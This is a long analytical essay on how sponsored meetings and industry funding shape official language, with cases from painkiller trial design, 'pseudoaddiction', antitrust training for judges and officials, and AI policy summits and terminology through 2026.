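Congress has 535 voting members, so a study of their offices could not reliably detect a ten-point rise even if every office applied, and a half-day summit would probably have no larger effect. The ten aides on the ITI Institute's Austin trip are far too few for this method. The realistic options are to study several sessions of a long course, with about 250 offices, or to study state legislators, who number more than 7,000. Using each office's earlier language as a baseline would reduce the number of offices needed if their habits are fairly steady from year to year.

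A third group could take the same syllabus from university lecturers with no industry funding, to separate the effect of sponsorship from the effect of teaching. The difference between the two courses is likely to be smaller than the difference between a course and no course, so this version would need many more offices and would probably have to be run at the state level.

Getting an organiser to agree may be the hardest part. The Intercept (2018) reported that Ash and colleagues got their attendance records from George Mason University, a public body. A private institute has no duty to share its lists, and its sponsors may not welcome any result, since a large effect would look like lobbying and a small one like a waste of money. If an organiser refuses a lottery but will share application times, researchers can still compare the last applicants admitted with the first turned away.

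## What earlier cases in medicine and technology show

Few organisers of AI events have a reason to assign places by lottery or share their attendance lists, so some of the fullest evidence on sponsored events comes from other industries. In pain medicine and competition law, lawsuits and records requests uncovered the organisers' own documents. In one hospital, researchers measured how much of a drug doctors prescribed after a sponsored trip. The same questions apply to each case: who paid, who attended, which term or practice changed, and what followed.

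### Private meetings on painkiller trials

In 2002 two professors, Dennis Turk at the University of Washington and Robert Dworkin at the University of Rochester, began inviting 30 or 40 people at a time to hotels in the Washington area to discuss how to test painkillers. They called the group the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials (IMMPACT). Officials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, attended free, while drug companies paid. *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?* (Gaffney, 2013) put the price at $25,000 a company for each meeting, and WORLD's *Pills and bills* put it at up to $35,000 a year. One of the organisers' emails mentions $20,000, so the price probably varied.

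Craig Mayton, an Ohio lawyer, obtained the emails from the University of Washington, and newspapers published extracts in October 2013. Ten years earlier, Dworkin had told Turk that the companies were getting "a huge amount for very little money", and the first benefit he listed was "impact on FDA thinking". When an Eli Lilly representative complained about a $20,000 fee, Dworkin called it "small change" for a company that wanted to take part. Each professor received up to $50,000 per meeting for their research. An uneasy NIH official considered bringing a packed meal to avoid eating a dinner that industry had paid for.

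Dworkin sent the email to his partner, not to a potential sponsor, so it is good evidence that he believed the companies were getting influence over regulators. It is weaker evidence that the regulators changed their minds, because organisers can easily overrate their own meetings. A better clue is a report in MM+M, a trade magazine for drug marketers, that Bob Rappaport, head of the FDA's painkiller division, had used material from the meetings in a slide presentation that showed their influence on the approval of new painkillers.

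An FDA spokesman defended the agency's part in the meetings, telling CBS News' *Reports* that the agency knew of no improprieties and that its scientists had a responsibility to understand the state of the science. He said recent discussions had been about how to design trials, not about any particular product. In 2011 IMMPACT became part of a formal partnership between the FDA, universities, companies and patient groups, which the agency described as one of many such arrangements.

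The point about products is fair, but a rule on trial design can be worth more to the industry than a favour to one drug, because it applies to every company's next application. The FDA has more than 30 official advisory committees, and GAO (2026), the congressional watchdog, describes how the agency checks their members for financial conflicts. IMMPACT was not one of those committees, so officials could hear much the same kind of expert advice there without the same checks on the experts.

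### How enriched enrollment works

Critics tied these meetings to a practice called "enriched enrollment". In an ordinary drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo from the start. In the enriched version common in pain research, all patients first knowingly take the drug for several weeks. Only those who tolerate the side effects and get enough relief, often a drop in pain of 30% or more, continue. Researchers then randomly assign them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, without telling them which. If the drug works, pain should return faster in the placebo group.

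The table follows an invented trial of 1,000 people.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Start on the drug, knowing what it is | 1,000 |
| Leave because of side effects | 200 |
| Leave because the drug helps too little | 200 |
| Enter the blinded comparison | 600 |
| Stay on the drug and still have relief at the end | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Switch to placebo and still have relief at the end | 135 of 300 (45%) |

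The trial shows a benefit of 25 percentage points among people who had already done well on the drug. It does not show that 70% of new patients will get lasting relief. If all 600 had stayed on the drug, about 420, or 42% of those who started, would have had relief at the end. The comparison with placebo would also exclude the 200 people who left because of side effects, so a doctor who read only the comparison would think the drug easier to take than it is.

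There are good scientific reasons for the design. Pain trials often fail to detect drugs that work, and *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers hoped enrichment would make trials more sensitive. Patients also spend less time on placebo. Doctors tend to continue a painkiller only for the people it helps, so the blinded stage tests a choice they face in practice, whether someone who is doing well should stay on the drug.

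Enriched trial designs also face scientific objections. *Does opioid therapy enhance quality of life*, a review of chronic pain trials, treated these designs as a source of bias because they can overstate the benefit and undercount side effects. Patients who have already felt the drug's effects may guess when they have been switched off it. Some patients switched off opioids may also feel worse because they are in withdrawal, which makes the drug look better by comparison.

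Lehert (2026), in *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, tested some of these objections on 36 past trials, 22 of them in pain. On average, about 62% of the patients who started the drug reached the blinded stage. Neither the first stage nor the selection of patients significantly biased the estimated difference between drug and placebo, though both made the results more variable. This is reassuring about the comparison between drug and placebo, but 36 trials may be too few to detect a moderate bias. The analysis also doesn't show whether the results apply to the patients who dropped out.

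### From the meetings into FDA practice

Enriched enrollment predates IMMPACT. Lehert dates the design to 1975 and notes that a company had used it in a trial of nifedipine, a heart drug that the FDA later approved. Robert Temple, the senior FDA scientist most associated with the idea, had published on enrichment designs by 1994, eight years before the first IMMPACT meeting.

The group did discuss the subject at its June 2010 meeting, where Dworkin gave a slide presentation on making large trials better at detecting a drug's effect, according to IMMPACT. In December 2012 the FDA issued draft guidance on enrichment, and Temple called the approach "potentially powerful". The guidance covered drugs of all kinds, so the idea seems unlikely to have come from a group that met only about pain. The FDA published a final version in 2019.

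IMMPACT probably helped make the design normal in pain research. *Patient-reported health-related quality of life, work productivity, and activity impairment*, a paper on a trial of an opioid for back pain, cites the FDA's recommendation of the design and, separately, IMMPACT's view that it may make trials more sensitive. A company planning such a trial could point to both. The FDA was still hearing from the same circle in April 2023, when its advisers considered a long-term opioid trial. The agenda (FDA, 2023) lists Nathaniel Katz explaining the reasons for the trial's design and John Farrar speaking on enriched enrollment, and both appear on IMMPACT's published attendance list (IMMPACT, 2010). But pain research is a small field, and the FDA would have struggled to find experts who had never attended an IMMPACT meeting.

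The FDA approved Zohydro, a pure hydrocodone painkiller, in October 2013 after its own advisers had voted 11 to 2 against it. The drug's main trial used enriched enrollment. Kivela (2014), in *Critics of Zohydro ER Approval Suspect Conflict of Interest with Pharmaceutical Industry*, reported critics' allegations that the FDA had accepted this method because of the meetings, and that the drug's original manufacturer may have taken part in them. In February 2014, Senators Joe Manchin and David Vitter wrote to the University of Rochester asking who had paid for the meetings and who had attended, according to Gaffney (2014), in *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details*.

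The senators also suspected that the meetings had delayed tighter controls on other hydrocodone drugs. The FDA recommended those controls on 24 October 2013, about two weeks after Manchin first wrote to the agency, and they took effect a year later. The scandal may have hurried the decision, or the FDA may already have been close to making it. An earlier draft of the FDA's guidance, or notes by the staff who wrote it, would be better evidence than the order of events of whether the meetings influenced the agency's position on enriched enrollment. Comparing the painkiller division with FDA divisions whose staff had no such meetings would also help. If those divisions accepted enriched trials just as early, IMMPACT made little difference to the agency.

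Manchin's letter also shows how hard it is to write a rule about such events. He asked for details of every conference where anyone had paid the organiser more than $1,000. Gaffney pointed out that this would cover nearly every large meeting FDA staff attend, including a medical-device conference with registration fees of up to $2,595. An open conference with expensive tickets is very different from a meeting of 40 people chosen by the organisers.

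### "Pseudoaddiction"

In 1989 David Weissman and J. David Haddox published a report on one patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia who was in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain. His doctors gave him morphine every four to six hours as needed. Within days he was asking for doses early, naming the drugs he wanted, and moaning and grimacing to get them. Weissman and Haddox argued that he had undertreated pain rather than an addiction, and called this "pseudoaddiction". Their remedy was to believe the patient and control the pain, which in practice meant giving more opioids.

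The term "pseudoaddiction" shifted blame from the drug to the doctor. Doctors use "iatrogenic" for harm that medical treatment causes, and Weissman and Haddox applied it to harm from withholding treatment. A patient's demands for drugs, previously seen as a warning about the drug, were now a sign that the doctor was prescribing too little. This interpretation was probably right for a boy with cancer on too little morphine, but it was riskier for the much larger number of people with long-term back pain.

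Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, searched the medical database Medline and found 224 publications that used the term "pseudoaddiction". None had tested whether the condition exists. In 206 of them, the writers simply accepted it. Of the other 18, which discussed the idea critically or added to it, 12 supported it, four rejected it and two treated it as a social judgement about which patients deserve drugs.

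Supporters proposed ways to tell pseudoaddiction from addiction, but these depended on the patient's own account. A 2003 study of people with sickle cell disease used the same list of symptoms for both, counting them as pseudoaddiction if they occurred alongside attempts to control pain and as addiction otherwise. Others suggested giving more opioids to see whether the behaviour stopped, but Greene and Chambers point out that addicted people also stop seeking drugs for a while once they have them. The distinction hardly allows for patients who are both in pain and addicted.

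The evidence on funding is suggestive but thin. Greene and Chambers found company support on 22 of the 224 publications, nine of which listed Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Four of the 12 supportive articles declared company funding, and none of the six others did. If funding were unrelated to an article's position, all four funded articles would still be supportive about one time in six.

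Declarations also leave out a good deal. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) name several pain specialists who at some point consulted for, advised or received grants from opioid companies. Three of them, David Fishbain, Steven Passik and Lynn Webster, wrote or co-wrote five of the 12 supportive articles. Fishbain had been an expert witness for Purdue but did not disclose it in a 2008 article that played down addiction. The original 1989 report declared no company support, but Haddox later became a Purdue executive, and the idea was useful to Purdue whether or not it had paid for it.

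Gupta and colleagues also traced how the word spread by searching an archive of documents that opioid companies had to release in lawsuits. They found 3,666 that cited any of 15 scientific articles, including the 1989 report, in support of five misleading claims about opioids. Companies used the articles in training for sales staff and in continuing education courses for doctors, many of which the companies paid for. Organisations outside the industry then repeated the claims. In 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised that pseudoaddiction "should be ruled out" before anyone diagnosed an opioid disorder, and cited the 1989 report, which described a single patient.

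The term "pseudoaddiction" also reached the bodies that license doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, defined it in its model guidelines of 1998 and its model policy of 2004, and many state boards adopted versions of these. Opioid makers, including Purdue, gave the federation money in this period. A state board can take away a doctor's licence, so its definitions carry more weight than a lecture. The 2004 policy classed undertreatment of pain as a departure from good practice, and its definition of pseudoaddiction gave doctors a ready explanation for patients who seemed to want too much medication.

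Uptake is therefore well documented, but any effect on prescribing is not. Prescription opioid use in the United States rose fourfold between 1999 and 2011, and opioid overdose deaths rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010. Many things contributed to these increases, including neglect of patients in pain, heavy marketing, and insurers who paid for pills more readily than for addiction treatment. Gupta and colleagues did not try to estimate the articles' effect on prescribing, and their archive did not yet include the documents from Purdue's settlement. Greene and Chambers leave open whether the word helped cause the epidemic or only reflected a medical culture that was already changing.

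Passik and Webster, who had supported the term "pseudoaddiction", conceded in a 2011 paper with a colleague that doctors were using it far beyond its original scope. In 2016, 27 years after a report on one teenager introduced the term, the drug maker Endo agreed in a settlement with New York's attorney general to stop using it in marketing and training in the state.

### Prescriptions after a trip, and papers after a symposium

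*The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992), by James Orlowski and Laura Wateska, came much closer to measuring what an event does. Companies had flown doctors to holiday resorts for symposia, with all expenses paid. The paper compared one hospital's use of two drugs in the 22 months before each symposium with the 17 months after it. Both drugs were given only intravenously to hospital patients, so the pharmacy's stock records captured their use.

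| | Average use before | Average use after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 81 units | 272 units | 3.4 times |
| Drug B | 34 units | 87 units | 2.6 times |

Use of the two drugs at other large hospitals across the country did not follow the same pattern, so a general fashion for them is an unlikely explanation. Orlowski and Wateska also interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each symposium, and most thought the trip would not affect what they prescribed.

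The study covers only two drugs and two events, and its stock records show what the hospital used but not which doctor ordered it. Companies may have chosen a hospital where doctors were already becoming interested in the drugs, and sales representatives were probably visiting at the same time. Some of the increase could also reflect good decisions, if the doctors learned at the resort that a drug suited their patients. Even so, the doctors were confident that they would not be swayed, which is a reason to give little weight to similar assurances from congressional aides.

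Events can also change the published record that later readers consult. In *The Publication of Sponsored Symposiums in Medical Journals* (1992), Lisa Bero, Alison Galbraith and Drummond Rennie examined 625 symposia that medical journals had published, often as special supplements. The number published each year rose steadily from 1966 to 1989. Of the 625 symposia, 262 (42%) each had a single drug company as sponsor. These were more likely than the others to have misleading titles and to use brand names instead of drugs' scientific names, and less likely to have gone through the journal's usual peer review.

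The comparison can't show that sponsorship caused these faults, since a company might choose to sponsor topics and journals where standards were already loose. Bero and colleagues also didn't measure whether readers believed the articles. They did show how a promotional talk could become a citable article in a respected journal. A doctor who came across the reference years later would see the journal's name and might never learn who had paid for the meeting. In a 1996 follow-up, Mildred Cho and Bero found that 98% of symposium articles with drug-company support favoured the company's drug, compared with 79% of those without it.

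### The Global Antitrust Institute

Technology companies have paid for similar teaching in competition law, also called antitrust, which limits monopolies and mergers. The Global Antitrust Institute belongs to George Mason University's law school, which also houses the centre that taught economics to federal judges. A July 2020 New York Times investigation, much of which appears in RegTech Africa's *Big Tech Funds a Think Tank Pushing for Fewer Rules*, drew on the institute's emails and financial papers. Google and Amazon had given the institute hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Qualcomm had signed a three-year agreement worth millions. These gifts were a key part of the institute's $2.1 million budget for the year to June 2019. All three companies were facing competition inquiries.

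In 2019 the Global Antitrust Institute took about 30 antitrust officials from a dozen countries, including Australia, Brazil, China and Japan, to a beachfront hotel in California for a week of classes, and paid most of the cost. The teachers included a senior federal judge and a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission. Through Brazil's top competition regulator, the institute also offered Brazilian judges business-class flights. According to its website, its courses have reached more than 250 foreign judges and more than 230 enforcement officials.

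The central phrase in this teaching is "consumer welfare", a standard under which a regulator asks whether a company's conduct harms customers, usually through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Alternative standards give weight to other concerns, such as small rivals, workers or the political power of very large firms. Two of the institute's leaders, Joshua Wright and Douglas Ginsburg, argued for the consumer welfare standard in a prize-winning article, *The Goals of Antitrust: Welfare Trumps Choice*. The standard suits a company like Google because harm to consumers is hard to show when a service is free.

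The institute did not introduce the phrase "consumer welfare". The legal scholar Robert Bork made it famous in a 1978 book, and the US Supreme Court used it the following year, nearly two decades before Google existed. The institute could only have affected how officials apply it to digital markets. According to Times extracts in *A captive academic mouthpiece for Big Tech* (Alphabet workers news, 2020), the reading list for the California course included a paper by Hal Varian, later Google's chief economist, who argued that the usual signs of monopoly do not apply to technology companies. An official who returned home and repeated that argument would be better evidence of the institute's influence than one who used the phrase "consumer welfare".

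The Global Antitrust Institute presents its courses as a way to bring sound economics to officials and judges. Its *Economics Institute for Competition Enforcement Officials* lists teachers who once led the American competition agencies, and small countries may have few other places to get such training. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, said the examples were one-sided and always showed markets working well. The teachers' experience, though real, doesn't answer that complaint. But Valletti was also a party to the argument, since he had served at the Commission while it was fining Google.

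The Times found it difficult to determine the institute's impact. Brazil's competition tribunal dismissed three investigations of Google in 2019 for lack of evidence, but it might have done so without the training. If the courses were meant to prevent stricter regulation, they failed in at least some of the other countries that sent officials to California. Australia was investigating Google by 2020, and in 2024 Japan passed a law to limit Apple's and Google's control over smartphone software.

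The relationship with Brazil is the easiest to see. Alexandre Cordeiro Macedo, who became head of the country's competition authority in 2021, also held the title of distinguished scholar at the institute. He taught Paraguayan officials alongside its director in 2023 and gave the main speech at its dinner in Brazil in May 2024, which the heads of more than 15 competition agencies attended. The institute's Latin America director had headed the unit that gave technical advice to the Brazilian authority's president. By then Brazilian officials were sources of the institute's message as well as its audience, so it is hard to tell which side was influencing the other.

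The institute continued its work despite bad publicity. It restarted its course for officials in December 2022 after a two-year break. Wright, its former head, resigned from the university in August 2023 after former students accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. That October, the institute and its sister centre ran a course on digital markets (Global Antitrust Institute and Law & Economics Center, *Economics Institute on Understanding Digital Markets & Antitrust*, 2023). In November 2024, it sent comments on digital platforms to Australia's regulator (Lipsky, Ginsburg and colleagues, *Comment of the Global Antitrust Institute*, 2024).

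Nearly 60 U.S. federal judges had attended its seminars over several years, in places such as Hawaii, Portugal and Florence, and many of them were overseeing major competition cases, as The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) later reported. One judge's form, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia's *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report* (2022), records six days on Maui and a session on assessing competition in digital markets. Because judges sign their opinions, a researcher could repeat the comparison that Ash and colleagues made for the older economics course. Competition cases are rare, though, and 60 judges may not produce enough of them for that comparison.

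### How AI differs

Greene and Chambers could search for one word from pain medicine over 24 years because doctors kept using it. Official language about AI can change within months, as it did when the White House replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in September 2026. A five-year study of a phrase might end up counting one that officials had abandoned. Definitions, test procedures and exemptions are better to follow, since they can remain in use after a name changes.

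Medicine also has better measures of what follows a sponsored event. Pharmacies record every dose, and hospitals count overdoses. A sponsored AI event is more likely to affect the wording of a bill, a budget line or a decision not to regulate, and there are no comparable records of those effects. The FDA and its critics could also use data from dozens of finished trials to argue about enriched enrollment. There is much less evidence on whether auditing an AI model prevents harm, so when a company recommends one kind of audit, an official has less to check the recommendation against.

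The internal papers became public because the University of Washington and George Mason University, as public bodies, have to answer records requests, and because courts forced the opioid companies to release theirs. SCSP and the ITI Institute are private and don't have to answer such requests, but their public partners do. Four of the speakers on the Austin trip came from the University of Texas, so a researcher could ask the university for its emails with the organiser, which might include a briefing note or a request to stress a particular theme.

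The companies that paid to attend IMMPACT all gained from trials that were more likely to show a drug working. AI companies disagree about what they want from government, as their comments on the White House's action plan showed. An AI event with several sponsors may therefore expose officials to disagreement, which the painkiller companies had less reason to provide. A researcher who finds a sponsor's phrase in a bill has to ask which sponsor it helps. AI events are likely to resemble IMMPACT most on subjects where the companies agree, such as faster permits for data centres and more electricity to run them, because nobody on stage has a reason to object.

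## Ruling out other explanations

An official who repeats a sponsor's phrase after an event may have picked it up from the week's news or another government, or may already have held the view it expresses. Lawyers may also remove a phrase that an official did pick up at an event, so its absence from a law doesn't show that the event had no effect. A researcher can often tell these explanations apart by putting public documents in date order.

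### Everyone reacts to the same news

A new product or a crisis can lead many officials to start using the same phrase at about the same time. If that is why a phrase caught on, its use should grow as fast in offices that sent nobody to the sponsored event as in those that sent someone. It should also grow in countries where the sponsor held no events, and the increase should begin with the product launch or crisis rather than with the event.

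The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best example of another explanation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how quickly governments reacted. In March 2023 British ministers still thought it "premature" to regulate the models behind such chatbots. By the end of June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had added "general-purpose AI systems" to its version of the AI Act. President Biden's order on AI followed in the autumn. London, Brussels and Washington have different lobbyists and conferences, so the chatbot is a much simpler explanation for their sudden concern than any sponsored event.

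The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain which words policymakers chose. The British white paper of March 2023 used "foundation models", while the European Parliament preferred "general-purpose AI". In July 2023 researchers, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a paper on "frontier AI regulation", meaning rules for only the most powerful models. The same month OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

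ChatGPT had already made Britain worry about AI, but the word "frontier" probably came from the companies or researchers working with them. The word mattered because it pointed to rules that would not apply to most AI companies. Anyone could have learned it from the paper, which was public, without attending a sponsored event. Anderljung, who co-wrote the history, was also the paper's lead author and so is not a neutral source. When several terms exist for the same thing, an official's choice of term is better evidence of influence than increased attention to the topic.

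### The host chooses the words

Governments also hold events and invite companies to them, so a phrase may spread from the host to the companies. If so, it should appear first in the host's own papers, and companies should start using it afterwards and drop it when the next host prefers another. The four government AI summits are a good test because the name changed each time while many of the same companies kept attending.

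| Summit | Words in the declaration or programme | The companies' part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Frontier AI"; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Three AI chiefs had urged Sunak to lead a summit; developers agreed to work with governments on testing models |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | "Safe, innovative and inclusive AI" | Sixteen companies promised frameworks for managing severe risks |
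| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet" | Executives spoke, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | "People, planet and progress" | Executives spoke, and a trade expo ran alongside |

The first three entries come from the declarations, and the New Delhi entry comes from the summit's themes. At Bletchley, 29 signatories, including China and the United States, warned of catastrophe. The Paris declaration included "safe" as one of seven adjectives in a list of aims, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

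The summits' names fit each host's domestic goals. Sunak hoped to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation, Macron wanted investment, and India wanted to talk about development. France planned its programme during 2024, the year the companies signed their safety commitments in Seoul, so it was not simply copying them. The companies may then have adapted to the hosts, which would fit the contrast between Amodei's cautious remarks for Bletchley and Pichai's eager post about Paris.

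Companies had more influence over the contents of the declarations than over their titles. The promises that governments collected in Seoul drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to Ritchie and colleagues. A researcher who compared only the titles would miss this.

A wider agenda does not necessarily reduce the companies' role. Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summit's broad programme could draw in many more technology companies. They wanted the series to concentrate on the most advanced AI, and they proposed including the leading laboratories in that part of the discussions, at least as observers, because these companies build the systems. Two of the 30 authors worked for Google DeepMind, and another, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI.

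### Did industry capture Bletchley?

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the Bletchley summit reflected "complete industry capture of this conversation". She feared that if companies set the tone, any regulation that followed would protect their position.

The dates give her some support. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak, discussed the danger of extinction and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one the next month. A House of Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that a summit be held in London by the end of 2019, but it wanted to discuss ethical uses of AI and considered "superintelligent machines" a distraction from more ordinary problems. The companies could therefore have supplied the 2023 summit's theme, though independent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were also warning of extinction in May.

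The organisers argue that the summit reduced the companies' control. Shortly before it opened, Sunak said that only the developers were testing their models, and added, "We should not rely on them marking their own homework." He turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million to do its own tests. His team also invited China over the objections of hawks in his party, because it thought an agreement without China would mean far less.

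The institute couldn't force a company to hand over a model, and Sunak did not propose a law. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the institute for moving as quickly as a start-up. His praise could mean that it was good at its job, or that the companies it tested found it comfortable to work with.

Companies probably helped bring about the summit and its theme. There is less reason to think they used it to prevent a law, because British ministers had already decided against one in March, two months before the meeting with Sunak. Ordinary lobbying could have influenced that earlier decision. The best way to test Kak's concern about tone is to list the subjects other groups were asking governments to discuss in 2023, such as jobs, and check which were on the programme. France put the future of work on its agenda fifteen months later, which suggests that a different host could have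 done so earlier.

### Why Britain's institute changed its name

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have wanted to sound closer to the new Trump administration, and judge that the institute's basic aims stayed the same. Ministers did say it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kara Frederick, then a conservative technology-policy expert and later an assistant to Trump, had called "AI safety" a "radioactive" term in some very conservative circles.

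The companies don't appear to have asked for the word "safety" to be dropped. In late 2024 dozens of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to keep the American AI Safety Institute. Their trade association ITI, whose charity later took House aides to Austin, was a lead signatory. The letter was about the institute's survival, not its name, but it makes it unlikely that the companies campaigned against the word. The Trump administration renamed the American institute anyway, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anyone counting "AI safety" in British documents would find a sudden fall in early 2025, and could easily mistake it for a policy change caused by something said in Paris.

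### "Super intelligence" and self-policing in autumn 2026

Officials and companies both changed their language in autumn 2026, close enough together that the order of events is easy to get wrong.

| Date | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, Oxford philosopher | *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines that surpass human ability |
| June 2026 | AI executives who had backed deregulation | Trump's ad hoc crackdown is worse than anything Biden proposed |
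| September 2026, before the 22nd | Trump, in online polls | Asks his followers to choose a new name for AI |
| 22 September | Trump, at the United Nations | "Super intelligence" in all US documents; "encourage it, not rein it in" |
| 29 September | Trump, on the day of a White House lunch | AI leaders "have to self-police" |
| 30 September | Gavin Newsom, governor of California | State agencies will keep "artificial intelligence" |
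| Second week of October | Founders and investors at San Francisco Tech Week | Praise for the government's hands-off approach |

Scholars and companies used "superintelligence" years before Trump did, but he gave it a different meaning. In the industry it usually refers to a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. Stanciuc reported that under Trump's order the term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, which can include quite simple software that makes predictions or recommendations. If officials had taken the idea from a company's keynote, they would probably have kept the word for the most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would limit the word to those systems, according to Giella.

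Trump's motives also seem to have been his own. At the United Nations he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, linked the new name to protests over data centres and fears about jobs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gave another reason, that the old name implied the tools merely copy human thinking.

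The polls do not show where Trump got the word. Walker reported that "superior intelligence" had won at least one poll, while Stanciuc reported that "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Trump wrote the options, so his followers could only choose between names he already had in mind. He may have heard "superintelligence" from Huang or Zuckerberg, or in news of that month's warnings about AI, so a common cause is possible here too.

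Official usage is still uneven. Giella found that the State Department calls one programme its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down the page. Six of the 12 Energy Department projects in a "Super Intelligence" announcement have "AI" in their names. Trump called people who keep the old term "the enemy", so an agency's use of the new term is better evidence that it is obeying him than that it has been persuaded.

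"Self-police" is easier to date. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reported Trump's remark on 29 September, when the White House also presented a voluntary agreement with AI companies. The founders' praise came the following week, in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), so Tech Week can't have been the source of the phrase.

The companies may still have influenced the policy. The 308-word voluntary agreement commits advanced AI laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. It was written before the lunch, and its drafts would show whose words it contains. Six company leaders signed the pages that Trump posted that day, but their signatures don't show that they wrote the text.

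Industry was also divided. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) described executives who had supported Trump's deregulation but by June disliked his unpredictable interventions. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of slowing AI development. Many of the people celebrating in San Francisco ran or funded younger companies. At one session they discussed AI-powered defence systems, and a speaker said the government was setting aside $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI's safety team, said the agreement was "no substitute for hard law".

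### The guests already agreed

Sponsors prefer to invite people who are likely to agree with the speakers. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that organises Tech Week, is led by one of Trump's science and technology advisers, so praise for the president's approach at its events shows that the firm and the administration already agreed. A White House guest list can be selective in the same way. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) named 19 executives and investors and ten officials, besides Trump and the Speaker of the House, but no union or consumer group. It also reported, before the lunch began, that the administration wanted to rely on the industry's own expertise. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president praised the same approach that day. The lunch can't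 explain this preference, because the administration already held it.

If guests already agreed with the sponsor, their papers from before the event should contain the phrase or the argument, and their language should change little afterwards. People who accepted an invitation but had to cancel should use much the same language as those who went. The proposed lottery for congressional staff would avoid this problem by assigning places at random.

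An event can be useful to its sponsor even if the officials who attend already agree with it. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims, by giving them information and doing some of their work. An official may leave a summit with the same opinion and a ready-made bill. A researcher who measured only changes of opinion would miss this effect, so bills, amendments and hearing questions are also worth counting. If allied officials who attended produce more of these than equally friendly officials who did not, the event probably mattered.

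### Lawyers take the phrase out

Lawmaking removes many framings, whoever supplied them. A minister can announce a "race" or a "human-centred" technology, but a statute has to state who must do what and which authority checks that they do it. If this is why a phrase is missing from a law, critics' slogans should be missing along with sponsors', while words for duties and procedures should remain.

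Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested this on the EU's AI Act. The European Commission received 440 position papers in its 2020 consultation, and Lake kept 326 after filtering by language and content. Software using hand-written rules picked out the sentences that made an explicit policy claim, about 9% of the total, and sorted them by theme. Lake grouped the papers by their priorities into six clusters, which did not match the usual division between industry and campaigners. For example, companies and business associations made up about 70% of the most industry-oriented cluster but also appeared in the others.

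Lake measured how closely each cluster's mix of themes resembled that of the Commission's 2020 white paper and then that of the final Act of 2024, using cosine similarity, which is highest when two texts cover the themes in the same proportions. From the white paper to the Act, the share of text about regulatory design and oversight grew most, and the emphasis on innovation and growth shrank. Similarity fell most for the industry and innovation clusters, least for papers about standards, risk categories and supervision, and by an intermediate amount for papers about rights. Rights remained in the Act mainly where lawyers could turn them into bans or requirements for human oversight. Innovation remained in specific measures such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision.

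These results are good evidence against the idea that an industry framing passes easily into law, but weaker evidence about who influenced the Act. Lake acknowledges that the comparison cannot establish cause because it does not follow the negotiations. The comparison also focuses on changes in similarity, so a cluster could lose the most similarity and still end up closer to the Act than another. Lake argues that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but coded only the white paper and the final text. Coding the proposal and the versions from the Parliament and the member states would show when each theme faded.

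A count of broad themes can also miss a company's success on a detail. Google had objected to the proposed requirement that training data be free of errors and complete. In the final Act, data must meet that standard "to the best extent possible". Other bodies had also asked for a softer rule, so this doesn't prove that Google's objection caused the change. But a qualification like this can matter much more to a company than a sentence about innovation.

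Standard legal terms can also create false matches. "Conformity assessment", a check that a product meets the rules, appears in the AI Act and in many companies' submissions. EU product law used the term long before the Act, so lawmakers and companies could both have taken it from there.

The same phrase can have more than one explanation. A shared shock and an industry term both played a part in the case of "frontier AI". The table shows the evidence each explanation would leave in the records.

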